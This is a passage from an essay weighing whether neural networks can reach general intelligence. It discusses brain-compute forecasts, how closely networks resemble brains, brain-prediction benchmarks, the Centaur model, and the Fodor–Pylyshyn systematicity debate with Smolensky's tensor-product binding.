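The highest anchor is all the computation done by the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors and their contemporaries, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The anchors in between drew on a mixture of brain size, genome size and the observed behaviour of artificial networks. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, added forecasts of spending and of hardware and software progress, and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040.

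Developers have already passed the lifetime figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI systems, puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Both are outside estimates, because the companies did not publish the numbers. How many human lifetimes they amount to depends on which speed one takes for the brain:

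| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | One lifetime of 10⁹ seconds (FLOP) | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |

Training Grok 4 took more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime, at every brain speed in Carlsmith's range. Neither Grok 4 nor GPT-4 matched people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, and GPT-4 could not reliably count the letters in a list. So a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough for AGI with present methods. Anyone who thought that networks lacked only the brain's computing power has to explain what else was missing.

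There are several possible explanations. Evolution may have built a great deal into a baby's brain, in which case counting only a single lifetime leaves out most of the computation. Present methods may learn less from each example than the brain does, as Sutskever thinks. Or the brain may do far more computation than Carlsmith's central figure. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Size may also matter separately from the amount of training. Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developer published its size in 2025, has about a trillion weights, a hundredth of Cannell's figure for the synapses in a brain.

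None of this refutes the claim that larger networks will reach general intelligence. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only about 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because she expected machines to need more training than people do. But developers can exceed that anchor's estimate by a factor of 500 without settling whether larger networks will reach general intelligence, so the estimate is not much of a guide to when it will happen.

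Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in a 2008 essay, in which he imagines talking to someone who wants to buy a computer that performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supposed speed of the brain, and expects intelligence to emerge from it. Asked to justify the number without mentioning the brain, the buyer has no answer. Yudkowsky had once used this kind of reasoning himself. In a 1996 article, as Chalmers records, he extrapolated hardware trends to predict a runaway growth of machine intelligence by 2021, though he later marked the article obsolete.

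In a long reply to Cotra in 2021, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains use that much power because of how they happen to work, and a machine that works differently will use a different amount. He thought the same was true of FLOP. The computing that a task requires falls as designers understand the task better, and we can't find out how far it will fall by measuring the brain. He also noted that Moravec had used this sort of reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level machines by 2010.

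The comparison with watts goes too far. More electricity doesn't make a given AI system cleverer, while more computing in training has improved networks fairly steadily for over a decade, so computing power is at least the right kind of quantity to follow. Cotra also allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing requirement would halve every few years. Yudkowsky's reply does succeed against the starting point. If we don't know which anchor is right, careful treatment of hardware prices and research budgets cannot make the date precise.

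This matters because the anchors are so far apart. Training runs have already passed the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolutionary figure of 10⁴¹ is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times the estimate for Grok 4. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold every year, developers would need another 24 years to reach it, and money and electricity would limit that growth long before then. Better algorithms could make AGI possible much sooner, but how much better they have to be depends on how much of evolution's work a training run has to repeat, which we can't determine by counting the brain's operations.

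## How closely do artificial networks resemble brains?

Counting the brain's operations treats it as the same kind of machine as an artificial network, and writers on AI often claim an even closer likeness. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), for example, describe the main innovations behind language models as mirroring processes in the cortex and in human memory. Their survey began as a project for a neuroscience course at the University of Georgia. Researchers have compared the units of brains and networks, how they learn, how much experience they need and their internal activity. The likeness is much closer in some of these respects than in others.

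### A single neuron

A pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, and inputs on the same branch affect one another. Much of this interaction comes from NMDA receptors, channels whose current depends on the voltage around them. Active synapses raise the voltage nearby, so the effect of one signal depends on activity at neighbouring synapses over the last few tens of milliseconds. An artificial unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which leaves out these interactions.

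Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how big a network has to be to imitate one such cell. They used a detailed computer simulation of a rat's pyramidal cell, not recordings from a living one. They gave the simulated cell random input, noted the milliseconds in which it fired, and trained networks of various sizes to predict the firing. They did the same for the simulated cell without NMDA receptors and for a simpler "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires at a threshold. The score in the table is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

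| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Complete pyramidal cell | Seven layers of 128 channels each | 0.991 |

Most of the extra depth therefore comes from one type of receptor. The peer-reviewed version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers for the complete cell. Human neurons seem to be harder to predict. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested predicted a simulated human cell less accurately than the corresponding rat cell.

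A neuron is not necessarily equivalent to a seven-layer network. Beniaguev and colleagues call their figure an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller network that works as well. Later work suggests that a smaller model is possible. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes an artificial unit with its own slowly fading memory, which matched the firing of the same kind of simulated cell using a few thousand adjustable numbers, compared with millions for the earlier design. A neuron also can't learn the way a seven-layer network does. On Beniaguev and colleagues' account, experience changes only the synapses, which correspond to the first layer, while the other layers represent the fixed physics of the cell.

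This mostly affects how much computation a network would need to do what brains do, not whether it could. If imitating each neuron takes seven layers, Sutskever's ten-layer network for a tenth of a second of thought would need about 70. That depth is ordinary today. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers. The number of units would grow much more, which is one reason estimates of the brain's computing power differ so widely.

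### Could a brain use backpropagation?

Backpropagation trains nearly every leading AI system, but neuroscientists have doubted since the 1980s that a brain could run it. The formula for correcting a hidden unit shows why. If unit j feeds into m units in the next layer, its error signal is

δⱼ = f′(sⱼ) · (w₁ⱼδ₁ + w₂ⱼδ₂ + … + wₘⱼδₘ)

where δ₁ to δₘ are the error signals of those m units, w₁ⱼ is the weight from unit j to the first of them (and so on), and f′(sⱼ) is the slope of j's own function at its current input.

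In this formula, errors travel back through the same weights that carried signals forwards. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that stay matched to the first set as both change. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists further difficulties. Adjusting a neuron's synapses would require the slope of that neuron's own function, and could not happen until errors had come back from every later layer. The errors would also have to change those synapses without affecting the neuron's activity.

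The weight transport problem is less serious than it first looked. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced the backward weights with fixed random numbers, and networks with several layers still learned. If a hidden unit feeds a single output and its backward weight has the same sign as its forward weight, the unit gets a correction of the wrong size but in the right direction. If the signs differ, the correction goes the wrong way at first. But the error pushes the unit's activity in the direction set by the backward weight, and the forward weight changes in proportion to that activity. Over many examples, this pulls the forward weight towards the sign of the backward weight, and the corrections begin to help.

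This worked well on small problems. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Lillicrap, tested it and related methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, and found them much worse than backpropagation.

A second approach removes the separate error channel. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), proposed that feedback connections change the activity of neurons in earlier layers, nudging it towards what would have produced a better result. Each neuron can then compare its activity with and without the nudge and use the difference to adjust its synapses. This needs only information available at the neuron and approximates the correction backpropagation would make.

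In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed circuit in which each area of a simulated cortex has two populations of pyramidal cells, one that represents the stimulus and one that signals errors. The voltage in the body of a representation cell settles at a weighted average of the predictions from other areas and the signals from local error cells. When the errors have only a small influence, the cell behaves like an ordinary artificial unit, and the small shift in its voltage determines which way its synapses change. The circuit learns continuously, with no separate forward and backward passes. The connections between areas follow measurements from the visual cortex of macaques. Max and colleagues report that the circuit learns across many areas about as well as ordinary networks do, and that rival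 models, which compute errors inside the dendrites, fail beyond two areas.

A simulation can show only that cortex might learn this way. The design also requires the cell to add predictions and errors linearly, but Max and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which input from the upper layers of cortex amplified a cell's response nonlinearly. They suggest other cell shapes that would avoid the problem. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues found more direct evidence by having mice control a device with a handful of their own neurons, some of which pushed it the right way and others the wrong way. Signals in the dendrites differed between the two groups, as expected if each neuron receives its own correction and not just a general signal of success or failure. However, many learning rules besides backpropagation would also involve individual corrections.

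The old objection that nothing like backpropagation could happen in a brain now looks too strong. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* adds the indirect argument that networks trained to classify images or navigate develop units that respond like neurons in the corresponding parts of the brain. But similar tasks could also produce similar units, whatever the learning rule.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

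The largest known difference between artificial networks and brains is how much experience they need. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words, and that a typical large language model is trained on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Some models exceed that range. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the 100 million word figure for a child.

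The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what networks can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track, from sources such as speech to children, film subtitles and children's books. The organisers then check whether the model rates grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones, keeps track of objects moved between boxes, and forms the past tense of invented verbs as people do. The last test revisits the 1986 dispute about past tenses. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organisers want more efficient training methods and models similar enough to people that researchers might learn something about children from experiments on the models.

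Models trained on small amounts of text have learned grammar surprisingly well. The best entries in the BabyLM Challenge's first year, which used an improved architecture, outscored models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's own tests. This challenges the view that grammar has to be innate. The results are weaker for abilities closer to general intelligence. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, looked into testing the models on some tasks by prompting alone, with no worked examples or task-specific training, but decided against it because models trained on so little data do not reliably learn from what is in the prompt. They cite evidence that the internal mechanisms this requires appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, around 20 to 40 times the challenge's larger text allowance.

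A child gets much more than words, including sights, sounds, and adults who answer back. The organisers have tried to allow for this by accepting models trained on pictures with text for several years and, in 2025, by letting small models learn from a larger model's corrections. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no interactive entry beat the best text-only ones, and no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own baselines. Captioned photographs are a poor imitation of what a child sees, so these failures don't show that sight is useless for learning language.

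The comparison also overstates the gap because a language model's trillions of words teach it chemistry, tax law and dozens of languages, which no child learns. The gap is still real, even if 110,000 is a bad measure of it. Children pick up new words from a few uses, while the BabyLM models can train on their whole corpus ten times.

### Predicting the brain from a network

Many neuroscientists think the best evidence of likeness is that a network's activations can predict activity in the brain. Suppose a volunteer in a scanner reads several hundred sentences. Researchers record how strongly one small patch of cortex responds to each sentence. They then give a language model the same sentences and copy out the activations in one of its layers, perhaps a thousand numbers per sentence. Next, they look for a set of weights that turns these numbers into the response of the patch:

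predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the model's activations. Researchers choose the w's, without changing the model, so that the formula fits the brain responses to most of the sentences. They penalize large w's because there are more activations than sentences, so an unrestricted formula could fit almost anything. They then use the formula to predict the responses to the remaining sentences and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Scanners are imprecise, and the same person's brain responds differently on different occasions, so even a perfect model could reach only a certain correlation, called the noise ceiling. To correct for this, researchers divide the model's correlation by the ceiling, so a model that reaches 0.24 where the ceiling is 0.32 scores 75%.

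Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues made this kind of comparison famous in 2014. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, while the animals looked at 5,760 images. They trained their network only to recognise objects, using no brain data. Its top layer accounted for about 49% of the explainable variance in the neurons' responses, well above earlier models, and a middle layer best predicted responses at an earlier stage of the pathway. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. In a 2016 review, Yamins and DiCarlo argued that a hard enough task has few good solutions, so training and evolution end up with similar ones.

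Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did the same for language in 2021. They compared 43 language models with recordings from people who read sentences or listened to stories, and the best models predicted nearly all the explainable variance in the responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better. However, the noise ceiling in the main scanner dataset was a correlation of only about 0.32, so even a model at the ceiling would leave about nine-tenths of the raw variation unexplained. Models with random, untrained weights also predicted the responses fairly well.

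More recent studies use better recordings. In 2025 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published a study of about 100 hours of real conversation, recorded from four epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. The researchers fitted a mapping from the activations of Whisper, a speech-recognition network, to the patients' brain activity. The mapping also predicted brain activity in conversations that had not been used to fit it, both when the patients spoke and when they listened.

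But making networks more capable no longer seems to make them more like brains. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) compared over 600 vision networks and found that larger ones behaved more like people, while their match to neurons levelled off. Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) followed language models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training. The match to the brain's language areas rose as the models learned grammar, but it was less closely related to their growing knowledge and reasoning. Once the models predicted words better than people do, further improvement no longer went with a closer match. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on only 100 million words already predicted brain responses almost as well as it ever would. If such a model scores nearly as high as one trained on vastly more text, the score cannot be measuring most of what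 makes the second model useful.

### Does good prediction show a shared mechanism?

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that these scores do not show that networks see as people do. Many features occur together in ordinary photographs. A cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network that responds only to fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond only to shape. To find out which feature matters, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other constant, as psychologists have done for a century.

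Networks often fail such tests. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People classified the pictures by shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network did so about 22% of the time. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues added a single dot to training images, whose position indicated the category, and networks learned to rely on the dot.

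The same worry applies to language. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the datasets that Schrimpf had used. Brain signals drift slowly, so sentences that a volunteer reads close together get similar responses. Splitting the sentences at random into training and test sets therefore puts neighbouring sentences in both. Feghhi and colleagues built a simple predictor that used only how close responses were in time, and on random splits it beat the language models. With a stricter split, sentence length and position in the passage explained why untrained models had done surprisingly well. The trained models kept a small advantage from their handling of context. These findings weaken the 2021 result a good deal, but not the later studies that test predictions on whole new conversations.

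*Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* describes vision networks whose confidence diverges from their accuracy under the same conditions as it does in people. According to the paper, this similarity may come from the images themselves rather than from any mechanism that networks and people share.

Defenders of the networks have replied that one network's failure doesn't discredit neural networks in general. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues called neural networks a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so that researchers can reject one hypothesis and write down another. This approach has sometimes worked. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found that standard networks coped badly with pictures full of fine random speckle,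 which people see through quite easily. After training on noisy pictures, the networks predicted how much noise people could tolerate in each image and matched brain scans better. The preference for texture has also shrunk. In 2023, a Google network with 22 billion weights relied on shape rather than texture 87% of the time.

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues added that critics had no better model to offer. A network at least makes a prediction for any image, and they proposed adding the psychologists' experiments to the tests that every model has to take. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abandon the research, but in giving it they concede most of Bowers's point, because the extra tests would be unnecessary if good scores on brain data were enough. Researchers also have to decide which failures count. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet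 and colleagues (2021) point out that we often don't know which human abilities a model has to reproduce, so we can't say what would refute it. If researchers can repair every failure with more training, the claim that "the brain works like a deep network" becomes very hard to test.

### Centaur

Researchers can also compare networks with minds by using them to predict human choices. Psychologists usually write a separate model for each kind of task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents a single model, Centaur, that predicts what people will do in many experiments. To build it, Binz and colleagues collected more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other subjects, and wrote each experiment out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 further to predict the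 choices, adjusting a set of added weights equal to 0.15% of the original number.

The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with flying carpets. Its activations predicted brain scans better than the original Llama's did, although the extra training had used no brain data.

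Bowers and colleagues replied that Centaur was a model without a theory. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven, and that it gave response times of a millisecond when told to hurry. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from several tasks, or replaced them with an order to give the same answer every time. On some tasks Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models did, which suggests that it was exploiting patterns in the sequence of choices rather than understanding the task. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur through whole experiments in which it made every choice itself. Its behaviour then diverged from people's, even in tasks where it predicted their next choices well.

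Centaur can still be useful as a benchmark for psychologists' simpler models. If it predicts people's choices much better than a simple model does, the simple model has missed a pattern, and Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve one such model. Centaur is weak evidence about AGI, because its general ability comes from Llama and the extra training taught it to reproduce human choices, including the bad ones.

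### What the argument for AGI needs

AGI could be possible even if artificial networks resemble brains very little, since a network may use any internal process to do what the brain does. High brain scores are unnecessary, and the findings of AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that language models can keep gaining ability without becoming more like the brain.

The claim that present training methods will produce artificial general intelligence does not depend on the brain using backpropagation. If the brain uses something close to it, that is encouraging, because it shows that such a method can produce human intelligence, given the brain's starting point and a human childhood. If it doesn't, the case for present methods has to rest on what trained networks can do.

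Efficient learning is harder to do without. More practice can make up for slow learning where examples are plentiful, but people also learn things from few examples, such as how a particular office works or what a new colleague means by "soon", and AGI would have to do the same. It need not learn them by the slow process that trained it, though. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, an ability they acquire only after inefficient training on billions of words. An inefficient method may therefore be able to produce an efficient learner, as evolution did. The argument from present methods depends more on how good that learner can become than on how closely its training resembles the way a child learns.

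## Can a neural network explain structured thought?

People can learn from a few examples partly because they reuse what they already know. A child who hears a new classmate's name once can then understand that the classmate pushed Sam, and also that Sam pushed the classmate. Fodor and Pylyshyn built their 1988 case against connectionism on this kind of reuse. Their argument runs:

1. Thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
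2. Classical symbol systems are systematic by default, because their complex symbols contain reusable parts.
3. Networks carry no such guarantee.
4. Therefore a network without classical symbols leaves systematicity unexplained, and a network with them merely implements a classical system.

*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), a paper that disputes the argument, calls this dilemma "potentially devastating" for connectionism.

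### Thoughts come in families

Fodor and Pylyshyn began with language. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. People learn vocabulary a little like this, since they can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". But no native speaker knows sentences this way. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then anyone who can think one thought must also be able to think related ones.

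Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals that can represent one relation between two things can usually represent the reverse. Otherwise, a trainer could teach some animals to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger. They admitted that this was an empirical question, but were "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare. They also applied the claim to inference. Someone who can tell where John went from a statement about John and Mary can still do so when the statement includes Susan.

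An older argument relied on productivity, the idea that people could in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists rejected it. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that hardly anyone can understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, and noted that people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". Their argument from systematicity doesn't depend on this dispute, because systematicity shows up in sentences of three or four words.

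A classical system might represent the thought that John loves the girl as loves(John, girl), using three symbols and a rule that lets any name fill either place. The same symbols and rule also produce loves(girl, John). In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one unit or pattern stands for the whole thought, so a network that has this thought need not have the reverse. They concluded that connectionism treats mental representations as a list, from which any item could be missing.

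A connectionist could add a principle that any network that can represent one thought can also represent the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the theory would then need a mechanism to enforce the principle, and that the only known one was a classical architecture.

### Behaving systematically and explaining why

Engineers could presumably build or train a network that handles both sentences, and Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied this. They recommended networks as a theory of how the brain runs its symbol system, which would make no sense if networks could not behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) therefore object to treating good test results as an answer to the challenge in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*.

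They imagine a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a and b are names and R is a relation such as "sees". The simplest way to store so small a language is probably a list of four items. A mind with that list behaves perfectly, but the list does not explain why every mind in the population has all four sentences. The theory that minds store lists allows 15 different collections of one or more sentences. The theory that minds combine names with R allows only three: aRa alone for a mind that has only the name a, bRb alone for a mind that has only b, and all four for a mind that has both. Only the second theory predicts that every mind with both names will have all four sentences.

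Behaviour can still help to decide which theory is right. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar toy language that the philosopher Gareth Evans discussed, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 parts and how to combine them, while another has learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand the same sentences until someone teaches them a new name, z, in the sentence Fz. The first speaker should then also understand z with the other predicates, as in Gz and Hz, but the second should not. A test on new combinations can therefore be evidence about a speaker's internal processes, although the score does not itself explain them.

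### How systematic are people?

Some critics deny the first premise, or at least doubt that it has a clear meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that once systematicity is carefully defined, the claim that thought is systematic is either trivial or false. It isn't obvious that anyone who can think that John drank the water can also think that the water drank John. If we count only the variants that a person can make sense of, the claim becomes true by definition.

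Smolensky questioned whether the parts of a thought stay the same in different contexts. In his view, the representation of "coffee" extracted from "can with coffee" differs from the one in "tree with coffee" or "man with coffee", and the versions share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. This is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. It would not be enough for the relations to resemble each other by both being transitive (if A has the relation to B, and B has it to C, then A has it to C). "Furrier than" is also transitive, but we can't infer anything about speed from the fact that rabbits are furrier than Ferraris.

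That answer works for the turtles, but people often reason less uniformly than it suggests. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle using cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only about one person in ten correctly chooses the vowel and the odd number. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version with a rule about beer and the legal drinking age. This rule appears to have the same logical form, but about three-quarters of the students chose correctly.

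Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that people should "pretty generally" have similar abilities for similar inferences, and a classicist can say that rules about what people are allowed to do have a different form after all. Still, the evidence for systematic inference is weaker than the evidence for systematic understanding, since people who fail the puzzle understand both rules.

### Do classical systems get it for free?

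The second premise also has a problem. Kenneth Aizawa, Robert Matthews and Robert Hadley each pointed out in 1997 that a programmer can write rules that make a classical system, too, accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had demanded in 1990 that a theory make systematicity a matter of natural law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that classical architectures clearly fail this test too.

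Goodale and Mascarenhas defend a weaker premise, that classical systems are systematic by default. To block some combinations, the programmer would have to sort names into classes and specify which class may fill which place. These extra rules would need a justification. But real languages are full of such rules. English allows "he saw them" and forbids "them saw he". This restricts speech rather than thought, but it shows that people don't always end up with the rule that is simplest for the theorist.

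Chalmers, who later made the emulation argument, objected in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rules out too much. If being a network rules out an explanation of systematicity, then human thought could not be systematic, since the brain is a network. The same would hold even for a network that implements a classical system. A classicist can reply that in such a network the symbol system explains the systematicity. But connectionists can likewise describe a special kind of network whose features explain why thought is systematic.

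### Tensor products

Several connectionists had already tried to build networks with structured representations. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) cited these attempts as proof that structured representation could not be the main point of disagreement. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gave a general method for representing such structures, which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

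Suppose that the pattern for John is (1, 0) and the pattern for Mary is (0, 1). Adding the two patterns gives (1, 1) for "John saw Mary" and (1, 1) for "Mary saw John", so the network loses track of who saw whom. Smolensky's solution is to give each role a pattern as well, say (1, 0) for the agent, who sees, and (0, 1) for the patient, who is seen. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out.) To bind a name to a role, the network multiplies every number in the name's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. The result is the tensor product, written with the sign ⊗. It forms a grid with one row for each number in the name's pattern and one column for each number in the role's:

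John ⊗ agent has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).

Mary ⊗ patient has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

The network adds the grids to represent the whole sentence.

| Sentence | First row of grid | Second row of grid | Sum of the name patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| John saw Mary | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Mary saw John | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

To find the agent, the network multiplies the grid by the agent pattern. It takes each row, multiplies its numbers by the matching numbers in (1, 0), and adds the products. For "John saw Mary", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The answer is (1, 0), the pattern for John. The same calculation on the other grid gives (0, 1), the pattern for Mary. An ordinary layer of units can do this because each unit computes a weighted sum.

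With these patterns, each of the four units in the grid has a plain meaning, such as "John is the agent". Fodor and Pylyshyn had already criticised such codes, arguing that "John-agent" and "John-patient" are as unrelated as any two labels. In Smolensky's scheme they are related, because both are built from the same pattern for John. The scheme also works when no unit has a plain meaning. For example, John and the agent role can both be (1, 1), and Mary and the patient role can both be (1, −1). The grid for "John saw Mary" then has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the grid for "Mary saw John" has the rows (2, 0) and (0, −2). Multiplying the first grid by the agent pattern gives (2, 2), which is twice John's pattern, and multiplying the second by it gives (2, −2), which is twice Mary's.

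In both examples the role patterns are at right angles. If they overlap, the answers get mixed up. Suppose the names keep their original patterns and the agent is still (1, 0), but the patient is (0.6, 0.8). "John saw Mary" then becomes (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and asking for the agent gives (1, 0.6), which is John with some of Mary mixed in. The network can remove the error by multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead, which gives (1, 0). Smolensky proved that such a correction exists whenever no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others.

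If a network has to represent more roles than there are numbers in each role pattern, it can't meet that condition, and its answers get gradually worse as it stores more. Smolensky's formula implies that, for randomly chosen role patterns, the total error equals the correct signal at about 13 bindings when each pattern has 100 numbers and at about 126 when each has 10,000. He called the estimate very conservative because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

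The method also uses a lot of units. If names and roles each need 1,000 units, the grid needs a million. A thought inside a thought, such as "Bill thinks that John saw Mary", needs another multiplication and up to a billion units. Later schemes, including the "semantic pointers" that Chris Eliasmith proposed for models of the brain in 2013, compress the result to keep its size fixed, which loses some accuracy.

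### Has Smolensky escaped the dilemma?

A network that binds names to roles in this way is systematic by default, in the same sense as a classical system. Once it has patterns for John, Mary and the two roles, it can represent the reversed thought without anything new. As Goodale and Mascarenhas note, Smolensky accepted that achieving this took ingenuity, while symbolic systems are systematic more or less automatically.

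It is harder to decide whether the network is classical. Under van Gelder's test, a classical representation must contain its constituents. In the second example, the grid for "John saw Mary" has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), while John ⊗ agent has (1, 1) and (1, 1), so nobody could point to the units in the full grid that hold John's part. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that constituents that are not there can't cause anything, so they can't explain why the network handles related thoughts alike. If the constituents are there, the network is an implementation of a classical system.

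The first half of this is unconvincing. The voltage in a radio aerial is the sum of the signals from every station in range. No part of that voltage belongs to a single station, but a tuned circuit responds to one station and ignores the rest. Multiplying by a role pattern similarly picks out one constituent. The rest of the network can then respond to John's being the agent even though he has no units of his own, so the constituents do have effects.

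The second half depends on what the network does with its grids. If it extracts each name, applies a rule and binds the results again, one step at a time, a symbolic program describes it exactly and Fodor and Pylyshyn are right. Smolensky wanted the network to weigh many soft constraints across the whole grid in parallel. He thought that networks that merely ran symbolic systems might be faster and more tolerant of faults, but "just as brittle". On his view, a symbolic description would be a good approximation that failed in predictable cases, such as when the network confused similar roles. Tensor products allow for this, but to show that it is true of people, researchers would have to find them making errors that his networks predict and a symbolic program does not.

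If neural networks only implement a symbolic program, that may also be less of a defeat for connectionism than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. They argued that most of the usual reasons for preferring networks, such as speed and resistance to damage, concern hardware and don't help explain thought. Even a VAX, a conventional computer of the time, is a network of threshold elements at a low enough level. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, answer that psychologists could ignore the hardware only if they already knew the full program. Someone who knows the rules of chess learns nothing about them from the shapes of the pieces, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from the fact that the eight pieces in the front row look the same. Psychologists are still working out the rules, because terms like "language of thought"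 leave most of the details open, and a network that filled in those details could change the theory.

The second horn also does little to the case for AGI, which still depends on whether training can produce the right system.

### The past tense as a test case

The debate centred on the English past tense because it combines a rule with well over a hundred exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model had to store the sounds of a verb in order, which is another binding problem. They coded each sound together with its neighbours. Smolensky showed that this code is a tensor product with many of its units removed, in which the roles are positions such as "between w and d". The code suits the regular past tense, whose ending depends on the verb's last sound. "Weed" gains a syllable, "buzz" gains a d sound and "bus" gains a t sound.

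The code cannot tell some words apart. Pinker and Prince's example came from Oykangand, an Australian language in which "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod straight. The longer word repeats some of the shorter one's triples of neighbouring sounds but adds no new ones, so the model would store both words identically. They also objected that the model received only sounds. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so it could not learn both "rang" and "wrung".

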